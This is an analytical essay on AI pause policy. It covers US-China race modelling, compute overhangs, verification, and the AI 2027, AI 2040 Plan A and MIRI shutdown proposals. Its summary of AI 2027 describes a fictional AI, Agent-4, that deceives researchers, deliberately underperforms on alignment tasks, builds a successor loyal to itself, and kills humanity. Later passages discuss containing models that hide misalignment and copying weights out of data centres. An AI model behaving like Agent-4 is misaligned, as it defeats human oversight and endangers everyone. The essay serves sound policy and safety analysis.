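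China could also respond to an American halt by concentrating its resources. *Why America Wins*, by the AI Futures Project, describes an earlier forecast in which the US leads by only three to six months despite having about five times as much computing power. American chips are spread over many companies, while the group imagined China putting most of its chips into one national project. In Gan's calculations, a rival that starts six months behind and gets only 41 percent of its progress from copying catches up in 7.6 months. A rival with as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months.

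A lead that comes from having more computing power can grow back after a pause. The following calculation is original and uses Gan's equations. Suppose the leader pauses at the Automated Coder for twelve months, until the rival draws level, and then restarts at full speed. After six months of racing, the leader has regained part of its lead. The rival is about three and a half months behind, and the leader could pause for roughly another nine months before the rival caught up. The leader would regain less if China spent the first pause building up its own chips and expertise.

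If American AI companies have poor security, slowing down early to improve it could help them keep their lead. Suppose they would reach top-expert-dominating AI in 18 months at full speed, but China would steal the model a month later, leaving them with a one-month lead. If they instead took 30 months and used the extra year to secure their systems, China would have to build the model itself. Even if China closed much of the gap in the meantime and was only three months behind, the American lead would be three times as long.

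This works only if security improves faster than the ordinary lead shrinks, and RAND's researchers expected the best protection to take years. Companies would also have to protect their algorithmic discoveries, which Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, points out can be stolen even from a company that never builds a dangerous model. A halt to research gives thieves fewer new discoveries to steal, but a limit on releasing models doesn't. Gan estimates that halving the rate at which a rival learns from the leader would lengthen the rival's catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9.

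How much a country gains by pausing alone also depends on what happens after it finishes takeoff. In Gan's example, if finishing somehow makes the rival's AI safe too, a year's pause with safety research lowers the chance of a catastrophe in either country from 80 to 29 percent. If the rival's takeoff continues instead, the chance falls only from 99 to 94 percent.

Slowing down alone late in takeoff can be riskier than racing. A monthly limit on risk in the leading country raises the combined risk from 80 to 97 percent, even on the more favourable assumption, because the rival catches up just as both countries' models become most dangerous. Spreading the delay over the whole takeoff, with 5 percent of computing power for research and 25 percent for safety, lowers the combined risk to 41 percent.

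### Computing power and algorithms

A compute overhang is computing power that accumulates during a pause and speeds up progress afterwards. Chips in use during the pause can still add to it, because a company could serve customers with them and move them back to research once the rules allowed it.

If computing power doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, a lab has four times as much after a one-year pause and can do research twice as fast. A takeoff that would have taken 18 months without a pause would then take about 11 months, or about six and a half after a two-year pause.

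A late pause also speeds up the development that follows, but over a shorter and more dangerous stretch. On Gan's full-speed path, the last five months of takeoff cover about 65 percent of the capability scale. A year's pause at the start of takeoff shortens that stretch to about three and a half months, and a year's pause just before it shortens it to under three months.

Faster progress means less time with each dangerous AI model, which counted in favour of a pause in Gan's first model. But it also gives people outside the labs less time to adjust. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, worries that an overhang could harm a society that hasn't adapted to the built-up progress. Governments could reduce the problem by limiting research computing after the pause as well. Gan assumes such a limit when comparing start dates, so the lab in that comparison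 returns to its original pace after the pause.

Algorithms are harder to hold back, because researchers can improve them with modest experiments that inspectors might never notice. As algorithms improve, Carlsmith notes, any computing power that escapes the restrictions becomes more potent. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated in 2022 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in image recognition had halved about every nine months, with a wide margin of error. At that rate, a fixed limit on the size of training runs would gradually stop working, and after three years a hidden data centre a sixteenth as large would be enough to break the pause.

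A real pause would slow algorithmic progress, since testing algorithms for the largest models takes a lot of computing power. The sixteenfold estimate also comes from years when nobody was trying to restrain the research. It is better treated as a warning about pauses that restrict only large training runs.

Some critics expect a pause to stall progress rather than build up an overhang. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that today's progress depends on a surge of investment, which a pause would end. In wolajacy's view, investors are easily frightened, restarting would be difficult, and a pause would "probably" amount to an AI winter, a long period with little money or progress. wolajacy considers this a disaster because never developing superintelligence seems worse to them than a moderate risk of extinction.

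Which effect is stronger probably depends on how long the pause lasts. Companies have already committed to buying chips and data centres, so computing power would keep growing for a while even if investors lost interest. Over several years, new orders would fall unless selling today's models was profitable enough to justify them. A short pause would therefore leave an overhang without an AI winter, while a very long one might end with fewer chips than people now fear. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, considers it a blunder to halt AI and resume "in a worse position later on", and prefers to adjust the speed of development. His objection is strongest against a short pause by one country, because that country could lose part of its lead and restart with an overhang.

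### Why an agreement becomes harder to keep

If the US and China paused together, neither would fall behind the other, and the pause could last much longer than a year. In Gan's example, the chance of catastrophe is 27 percent with a joint pause of 12 months, 7 percent with 24 months, and 2.3 percent with 36 months. These figures again assume that the first country to finish takeoff ends the danger from the other. Without that assumption, the chance of catastrophe with a 24-month pause is 79 percent.

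Each country would be tempted to cheat. Gan imagines a three-year pause that starts at the Automated Coder, with one country six months behind. If the follower secretly restarts its research, the leader has to find out and respond before the follower overtakes it. Both countries' models stay frozen during the pause, but both keep adding chips. A secret programme that starts later therefore has more computing power and catches up faster. This leaves the leader less time to respond, even though its visible lead hasn't changed.

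Gan then asks when both countries would still choose to cooperate. The illustrative values for a country are 2.5 if both pause, 1 if both race, and 3.2 if it cheats without being caught in time. If it is caught in time, the result is a race. If inspectors catch cheating in time with probability p, the expected value of cheating is 3.2 × (1 − p) + p. This falls to 2.5, the value of pausing, when p reaches 0.7 / 2.2, or about 32 percent.

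Inspectors therefore don't have to catch every cheat, but they have to work harder as the time to respond shrinks. The inspections also have to cost each country less than the 1.5 points it gains by pausing instead of racing:

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Cost of enough inspection | Worth paying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | Yes |
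| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | Barely |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | No |

The cost reaches 1.5 at month 18.9. After that, a voluntary agreement on these terms is no longer worthwhile for either country. The date moves a great deal when Gan changes the assumptions:

| Assumption | How long both countries would cooperate |
|---|---|
| Main example | Until month 18.9 |
| Both verifiably do the same safety research | Until month 25.5 |
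| Inspections cost half as much | Until month 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | Not at all |
| The leader needs two months to restart | Until month 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | Until month 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Not at all |

Shared safety research helps because it makes pausing safer, and therefore more valuable, without making cheating more valuable. A requirement to share it seems to be one of the easier terms to add to an agreement, since inspectors already checking how a country uses its chips could check its safety work too.

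The specific months aren't very reliable because Gan chose the values to illustrate the model. With the AI Futures Project's risk of 75 percent, rather than the milder risks in the main example, a race at the start of the pause is so likely to end in catastrophe that the leader would rather fall behind than restart. Its threat to restart therefore isn't credible, and no amount of inspection deters cheating. Safety research eventually makes racing safe enough for the threat to be credible, and the agreement works from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent, cooperation is worth so little that it lasts only a few days at the original cost of inspections.

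Gan's 32 percent is also a low standard for a treaty about survival. It makes cheating a bad bet on average, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. Governments would surely demand better odds, which would cost more. However, Gan leaves out repeated negotiations, which could discourage cheating because a country that expects to deal with the other for decades has more to lose.

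The shrinking time to respond is more believable than any of the dates. It follows directly from the growth of computing power, so an agreement that also limited new chips would slow the shrinking. By Gan's equations, if neither country added computing power, the follower's catch-up time would stay at about 15 months however long the pause lasted. *AI 2040* has a more drastic plan for surplus chips if a deal collapses.

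### Spending a limited pause early or late

Someone who expects only about 18 months of joint restraint has some reason to save it for later. In Gan's model, the follower's catch-up time never falls below 9.9 months while both countries race at full speed, because the leader keeps pulling ahead in capability as the follower gains computing power. After a year-long joint pause, it falls to 8.6 months. An agreement that began years before the Automated Coder could therefore become unworkable before either country had models worth pausing over, and the chips accumulated during the pause would then shorten takeoff.

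This is a weaker reason to wait until takeoff is well under way. There would still be enough time to respond at first, but the overhang would speed up the most dangerous stretch. A country that slowed down alone that late could also let its rival catch up at the worst moment. On these assumptions, a single limited pause is best used near the threshold, especially if the two countries agree beforehand on how to restart.

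A pause can also be used to secure a longer one. Larsen and Dean estimate that limiting research to 15 percent of computing power from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year. They don't expect a year to be enough to prevent an AI takeover, so they would use it to put a more durable agreement in place. If that succeeded, losing part of the American lead during the first pause would matter little, because the longer pause wouldn't depend on that lead. If the negotiations failed, the US would have lost much of its lead before its models were at their most dangerous, and would have to race to win some of it back.

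## Scenarios of a late slowdown

Anyone who wants a late pause has to explain what would prompt it, who would order it, and what people would do with the time. The AI Futures Project has tried to answer these questions in long, dated scenarios. *AI 2027* (April 2025) is a forecast with two endings. In one of them, a company slows down in the middle of takeoff. *AI 2040* (July 2026) recommends that the US and China delay superintelligence by ten years. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have written two proposals for stopping sooner.

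### The two endings of *AI 2027*

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that leads its rivals by three to nine months and builds models mainly to speed up its own research. In early 2026 its algorithms improve 50 percent faster than they would without AI's help, and by January 2027 they improve three times as fast. China then steals one of its models, which keeps the leading Chinese company only months behind. In September 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human and makes algorithmic progress about 50 times faster. If ideas didn't get harder to find, a one-month lead at that pace would equal about four years of human progress without AI.

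OpenBrain's safety researchers then find signs that Agent-4 is working against them. Measurements of its internal activity suggest that it spends a lot of effort on deceiving people and on AI takeover. It also does better at some alignment tasks when researchers add random noise to that activity, as if the noise disrupted a deliberate effort to do them badly. An employee leaks the findings, and the government sets up a committee of officials and company leaders to oversee OpenBrain. The committee can go back to an older model and risk losing the lead, or continue with Agent-4 despite worrying but inconclusive evidence.

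In the race ending, the committee votes 6 to 4 to continue. Staff make quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the cause. Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to Agent-4, officials come to rely on the successor's advice, and in 2030 AI systems kill nearly everyone with biological weapons.

In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, the Oversight Committee votes 8 to 2 to restrict Agent-4. OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 had been using to communicate, so they have to write to each other in English. Researchers catch Agent-4 lying and shut it down. They return to older models and then train new ones that reason in readable text.

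OpenBrain loses most of its lead by slowing down. China has about 12 percent of the world's AI computing power and has put much of it into one national project, while competing companies divide up the much larger American total, so OpenBrain alone has little more than China. The president makes up for the lost lead by using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to give OpenBrain the computing power of the American companies trailing it.

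In Gan's model, four times as much computing power makes research twice as fast, so a company that had lost its lead but had four times its rival's computing power could do in six months what would take the rival a year. But a country can pool its computing power only once, and doing so helps only if the leading company wasn't already using most of it. Pooling also removes OpenBrain's American competitors and leaves a small committee in charge of the strongest AI in the world. By spring 2028, about half a year after the vote, OpenBrain has a superintelligence that obeys the committee. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing a podcast interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, describe the two endings as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power.

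In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the slowdown succeeds because researchers catch Agent-4 before it escapes and then learn to align its replacements within months. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025) calls the race ending the only realistic one and finds "wildly optimistic miracles" in the slowdown ending. The AI Futures Project wrote the race ending first, then added the slowdown to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point. Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, compares the slowdown to a "hail mary pass", a desperate long throw at the end of an American football game.

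Kokotajlo, who led the work on *AI 2027*, now expects alignment to take more than three months and probably more than a year. He argues that a model may hide its misalignment until nobody can correct it. Developers may also have to stop and redo training several times on the way to superintelligence, and making each model safe may take extra time. If he is right, a pause during takeoff that relies on one country's lead will probably be too short, even with pooled computing power.

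### *AI 2040* and Plan A

Plan A is meant to buy much more time in a scenario where superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030. The US passes a modest transparency law in 2027, and AI becomes the main issue in the 2028 presidential election. By 2029, AI can do some people's jobs and is close to automating AI research. After several alarming new models, the American government has concluded that it can't control the race alone, and the new president offers China a deal. China accepts because it has similar fears and is losing the race.

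The plan then has four stages:

- **From 2029:** The two countries declare their computing power, stop all new training runs, and negotiate the rules for resuming.
- **Early 2030s:** Companies train stronger models in data centres that both countries inspect. The two governments set a ceiling on capability and raise it together.
- **2035:** They pause at top-expert-dominating AI and use it to work on alignment.
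- **2040:** Once people are confident that the AI systems are aligned, they give them control of a few critical functions, such as nuclear weapons, and development continues to superintelligence.

Scott Alexander, who did some of the writing for Plan A, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) how the countries would check on each other. Only a few companies design or make AI chips, so inspectors can follow new ones from the factory. They can find most existing chips in huge data centres and trace others through sales records. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would locate 98.5 percent of them. The technology for monitoring what the chips are doing would take one to two years to get ready.

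Plan A would treat data centres that serve customers differently from those that do research. Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August that data centres for customers could have such slow connections between their chips that training a large model on them would be very inefficient. Conversations with customers would stay as private as they are now. Research centres would publish everything they did except the model weights, which covert projects could use and terrorists could strip of safeguards. Outside scientists could then see how companies trained each model and argue about whether it was safe. Other companies and countries would also catch up, which Kokotajlo wants because he fears that a few people could use the strongest AI to seize power.

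The pause in 2035 comes at about the time Bostrom expects safety research to become most productive. Kokotajlo doubts that people working alone could solve alignment in ten years. He thinks a billion AI researchers of human ability, working a hundred times as fast as people, might solve it in a few years, provided they aren't deceiving anyone. If the AIs fail, the pause can continue indefinitely.

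Until people can trust these systems, the plan relies on containing them. Their data centres would have such slow outside connections that copying the weights out would take decades, and guards would search everyone who left. AI systems from other companies would watch for suspicious behaviour and alert people. But the July attack on Hugging Face began in an environment that was meant to be closed, and employees at two companies reportedly doubt that they can contain models weaker than these. Developers in *AI 2040* have several years to improve containment first, with much less pressure to hurry, so containment is more plausible there than during a race.

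Daily life would keep changing quickly even with AI frozen at the level of top experts. Robots and AI workers could multiply so fast that countries would agree to limit economic growth to one doubling a year. By 2036 or 2037 only 8 percent of Americans would have paid jobs, and everyone would receive a share of the new wealth. Mowshowitz considers these forecasts too optimistic but thinks the plan would survive much slower growth. Slower growth would, however, leave governments with less money to compensate the people and companies that lost out.

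The plan is vague about how countries would make decisions. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that it covers inspection and enforcement in detail but contains almost no procedure for deciding what to allow. One of the scenario's writers replied that the group had debated this, and that even case-by-case negotiation between countries would be a significant improvement on the present. The vagueness is partly deliberate. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the group denies that the deal would create a central planner for the world. But if one government wanted to raise the ceiling and the other refused, the first could threaten to leave, and it would face this choice repeatedly for ten years.

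### The alternatives to Plan A, and how risky they are

In *AI 2040*, the presidential candidates of 2028 argue over five plans. From fastest to slowest, they are:

- **Plan D:** The US races to superintelligence as fast as it can.
- **Plan C:** It slows down by a few months for safety and stays ahead of China.
- **Plan B:** It does the same but also slows China down by force or pressure. The options run from strict export controls to cyber sabotage and, at the extreme, military strikes.
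- **Plan A:** It makes a deal with China to develop AI slowly and openly.
- **Plan S:** It makes a deal with China to shut frontier development down.

Plans B and C are fallbacks for a president who can't or won't make a deal. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* is roughly Plan C. It shows the plan's main limitation, that safety work has to fit within whatever lead the US has. Sabotage could lengthen that lead, but China might retaliate.

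Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15 percent even if countries adopt Plan A, which he compares to making everyone play Russian roulette. The closest figures for the faster plans are the group's August estimates of 75 percent at full speed (Plan D) and about 40 percent under strict limits on risk, which resemble Plan C. Those estimates cover only an AI takeover, whereas a total catastrophe could also include a war.

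The group also estimates how likely countries are to choose each plan, which is separate from how risky each plan is. It gave something like Plan A a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening. After the attack on Hugging Face, Kokotajlo raised his own estimate from 15 to 18 percent and lowered the chance of Plan D from 30 to 20 percent. The group therefore recommends a plan that it thinks governments will probably reject, but this can still be reasonable. If the other plans carried an average risk of 50 percent, raising the chance of Plan A by 3 percentage points would lower the overall risk by about one point, which is a lot when everyone's life is at stake.

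### Destroying surplus computing power

Plan A lets computing power grow throughout the 2030s, which would leave a large compute overhang if the deal collapsed. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, compares this to halting a fire at the gates of a city and then filling the city with dry wood. He calculates that the world would have about 100 times as much AI computing power in 2033 as in 2030, and about 10,000 times as much in 2040. He uses an AI Futures Project estimate that ten times as much computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that it would be closer to three times as fast, and Gan's model uses a similar rule.

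The choice of factor makes a large difference. The table shows how long an intelligence explosion would last if it would have taken a year with the computing power of 2030:

| The deal collapses in | Computing power compared with 2030 | Five times as fast per tenfold increase | Three times as fast per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100 times | 15 days | 6 weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | 14 hours | 4 to 5 days |

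A commenter on *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* thought an intelligence explosion could not happen that quickly, because some experiments take a week no matter how many chips a company has. The commenter is probably right about the shortest times, but even an explosion that took several months would leave governments little time to respond.

The AI Futures Project proposes "mutually assured compute destruction". If the deal collapses, all the data centres built under it are destroyed, leaving each country with roughly the computing power it had when the deal began. The US and China could each trigger switches that destroy the other's new centres. As a low-tech backup, the US would build its new centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada. Each country could quickly seize the other's centres in a crisis, so the owners would destroy them first.

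Davidson doubts this would work. A country that cheated might finish its intelligence explosion before anyone noticed, or copy the weights and algorithms to safety just before losing its data centres. It could also secretly disable the switches or send troops to defend the sites. The arrangement gets more complicated once a third power, such as Europe, can build frontier AI, because the US would then have to rely on China to destroy the European centres within China's reach.

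He worries most that governments would choose not to destroy each other's data centres. Nuclear deterrence works because neither side wants to be destroyed, and China would likewise hesitate to destroy American data centres because it would lose its own. China would also fall further behind the US. In Plan A it has rather more than half as much computing power as the US by 2040, but without the new centres it would have only a tenth as much. To keep the cheater from rebuilding quickly, the two sides would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the economy.

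Kokotajlo replies that the destruction scheme is a fail-safe, and that countries could adopt Plan A without it at greater risk. He also thinks frightened governments might well fire missiles at each other's data centres anyway if the deal collapsed, and that switches and swapped locations would make this less likely to start a world war. This is a good reason to include the scheme, but it doesn't answer Davidson's main worry, because a government that would rather race than lose its data centres wouldn't press the switch or fire the missiles. Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems destroy the data centres without human approval. That would require people to trust AI a great deal, when the purpose of the deal is to find out whether they can.

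According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, Thomas Larsen, who led the work on Plan A, accepts that building more data centres is wise only if covert projects are such a serious threat that legitimate projects need to stay well ahead of them. Verification and the destruction scheme must also be reliable.

Davidson would instead ban new chips and chip factories first and let AI improve slowly through better algorithms. That would limit how fast AI could improve in a sudden race. But secret projects can get better algorithms more easily than chips, and the most efficient algorithms may produce models that reason in a form people can't read. He isn't sure which approach is safer. He prefers to start with algorithms because governments could add chips later but would be very reluctant to destroy chips they already had. This argument seems strong because it holds even if he is wrong about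 which approach is better.

He also worries that Plan A would leave China in a stronger position if the deal failed, because China would have gained published American algorithms and a larger share of the world's chips. Even so, he is sympathetic to the plan and thinks it lowers the risk of an AI takeover by more than it raises the risk of Chinese domination.

### Stopping earlier

People who debate Plan A use "Plan S" for any agreement to shut down frontier development. The most detailed version, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, was published in November 2025. Countries would stop as soon as they agreed to, without waiting for AI to reach a particular capability. They would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of what *AI 2027* estimates GPT-4 needed, and monitor runs as small as a hundredth of that limit. Anyone with more computing power than 16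 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to keep it in a monitored facility. The agreement would also ban research that makes superintelligence easier to build or cheating harder to detect.

The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues would last until AI development could proceed safely, which might take decades. They think it would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it today, but that better algorithms could weaken it and that countries don't yet have the political will to adopt it.

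The AI Futures Project is sympathetic to Plan S but expects it to collapse within about a decade, for reasons that apply to any long pause. It also worries that a secret project using hidden chips could eventually overtake the legitimate projects under Plan S, because they would have stopped improving. Under Plan A, they would keep improving and stay ahead. The group estimates that if China concealed 1.5 percent of its computing power, a secret project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion.

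The group says people should prefer Plan S if they expect the deal to last and think stronger models would do little for safety or would be too dangerous. It says they should prefer Plan A if they expect the deal to break down and think stronger models would be helpful and safe. This is largely the same disagreement as that between early and late pauses, except that both plans include an international agreement.

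Nate Soares of MIRI calls Plan A the best concrete vision of a good future he has seen, but he doubts it would work as written. He expects people who do alignment research with AI systems to settle on wrong answers and to keep going when they should back off. He thinks Plan A's best chance is to produce evidence frightening enough to persuade world leaders to switch to Plan S. Switching would be easier than it sounds because both plans begin by tracking chips and stopping frontier training. The group's preferred version of Plan S is also a halt of several years followed by a planned restart.

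Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of MIRI describe a more gradual route in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (May 2025). They recommend first building an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict dangerous AI anywhere in the world. Governments would later use it for an internationally coordinated "Halt". Barnett and Scher consider the risk of catastrophe unacceptable in the three other paths they examine, in which governments keep regulating AI as lightly as they do now, the US government races to build advanced AI itself and control its development worldwide, or countries hold each other back with threats of sabotage.

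The Off Switch would let governments prepare to stop AI development before deciding whether to stop. Governments that disagree about the danger could still build it together, and they could use it before Plan A's 2035 pause if a model frightened them. But building the switch wouldn't settle what would justify using it. A government that had paid for it might still wait too long, especially if its companies were ahead.

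| | *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | *AI 2040*, Plan A | Plan S agreement | Off Switch and Halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging research | Fear of the race after the 2028 election | Countries agree to stop | Governments decide the danger justifies it |
| Capability when it starts | Better than any human AI researcher | Close to automating AI research, then a second pause at top-expert level | Whatever exists when countries sign | Whatever exists when governments act |
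| Who decides | A committee of ten from one company and its government | The US and China | A coalition led by the US and China | Governments acting together |
| Length | A few months | About ten years, including a five-year pause | Open-ended, perhaps decades | Open-ended |
| Use of the time | Replacing Agent-4 with more readable models | Alignment research by AI systems, sharing of power and wealth | Alignment research without stronger models | Preparation before the halt, safety work during it |
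| What has to go right | Researchers solve alignment before the lead runs out | Containment, inspection and the deal all last | The deal lasts and finds hidden projects | Governments use the switch in time |

### Plan A's dates after the November forecasts

When the AI Futures Project published Plan A, Larsen's median date for superintelligence without a deal was 2030. Kokotajlo already thought 2030 was somewhat late. By November the group gave top-expert-dominating AI roughly even odds of arriving before 2028. In the version of *AI 2040* without a deal, superintelligence follows two months after that milestone. If both estimates are right, superintelligence could arrive in early 2028, months before the election that is supposed to produce the deal.

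Moving every step two or three years earlier would fix only some of these problems. The monitoring technology needs one to two years, so a programme that started today would finish between late 2027 and late 2028. The next president doesn't take office until January 2029. A deal signed after companies had raced to top-expert-dominating AI would also skip the gradual increase in capability through the early 2030s, when developers are supposed to test their containment on weaker models.

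The early parts of the plan are easier to save. A simple halt to training needs less monitoring than the full system, since inspectors mainly have to check that data centres are only serving customers. Kokotajlo regrets that almost nothing important happens in the story before the deal with China. He now thinks the US should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. Domestic rules may be easier to pass and would slow Chinese progress too.

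Lifland's December proposal for an immediate American pause goes further in the same direction, and the group behind the best-known plan for a late pause now wants to begin with an early one.

### What writing a scenario can test

Kokotajlo calls his method "scenario scrutiny". It involves writing down, year by year, what each government and company would do, which can reveal conflicting steps in a plan that sounds sensible. Plan A's main aims, for example, are to buy time, publish research and spread AI widely. If the deal failed, these aims would together leave the world with far more computing power and more widely known algorithms, so the group added a fourth aim of making the progress reversible. Davidson's objections show where this fourth aim still conflicts with the rest of the plan. Working through the slowdown in *AI 2027* likewise showed that a company that stops needs some way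 to recover its lead.

This kind of writing is much weaker evidence about how likely the steps are. Each added detail makes a story more vivid but slightly less probable. In *AI 2027*, only four committee members vote differently between the two endings, and we can't learn from the story how likely real officials would be to change their minds. A happy ending also can't show that alignment is solvable, because the writers have to assume whether it is.

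Some of the steps can be checked against events. In *AI 2027*, AI makes algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast as they otherwise would in early 2026, and twice as fast by the end of the year. METR's study of Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 implied a factor of about 1.7, according to the AI Futures Project. This is a good match for a forecast from April 2025, although the two figures may not measure quite the same thing. But the group warned that its predictions were much less reliable after 2026, when all the votes, thefts and treaties that decide the outcome take place, and that progress in 2027 could be about five times slower or faster than in the scenario.

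The AI Futures Project drew on about 25 tabletop exercises when it wrote *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo wants officials to go further and hold war games in which some players try to make a plan fail. For Plan A, those players might look for ways to hide chips, stall negotiations or persuade a president not to destroy the data centres. He cites the Battle of Midway in 1942. In a war game before the battle, a Japanese officer playing the American side placed his fleet to the north and badly damaged the Japanese fleet. The planners ignored the result because they assumed the Americans didn't know the attack was coming.
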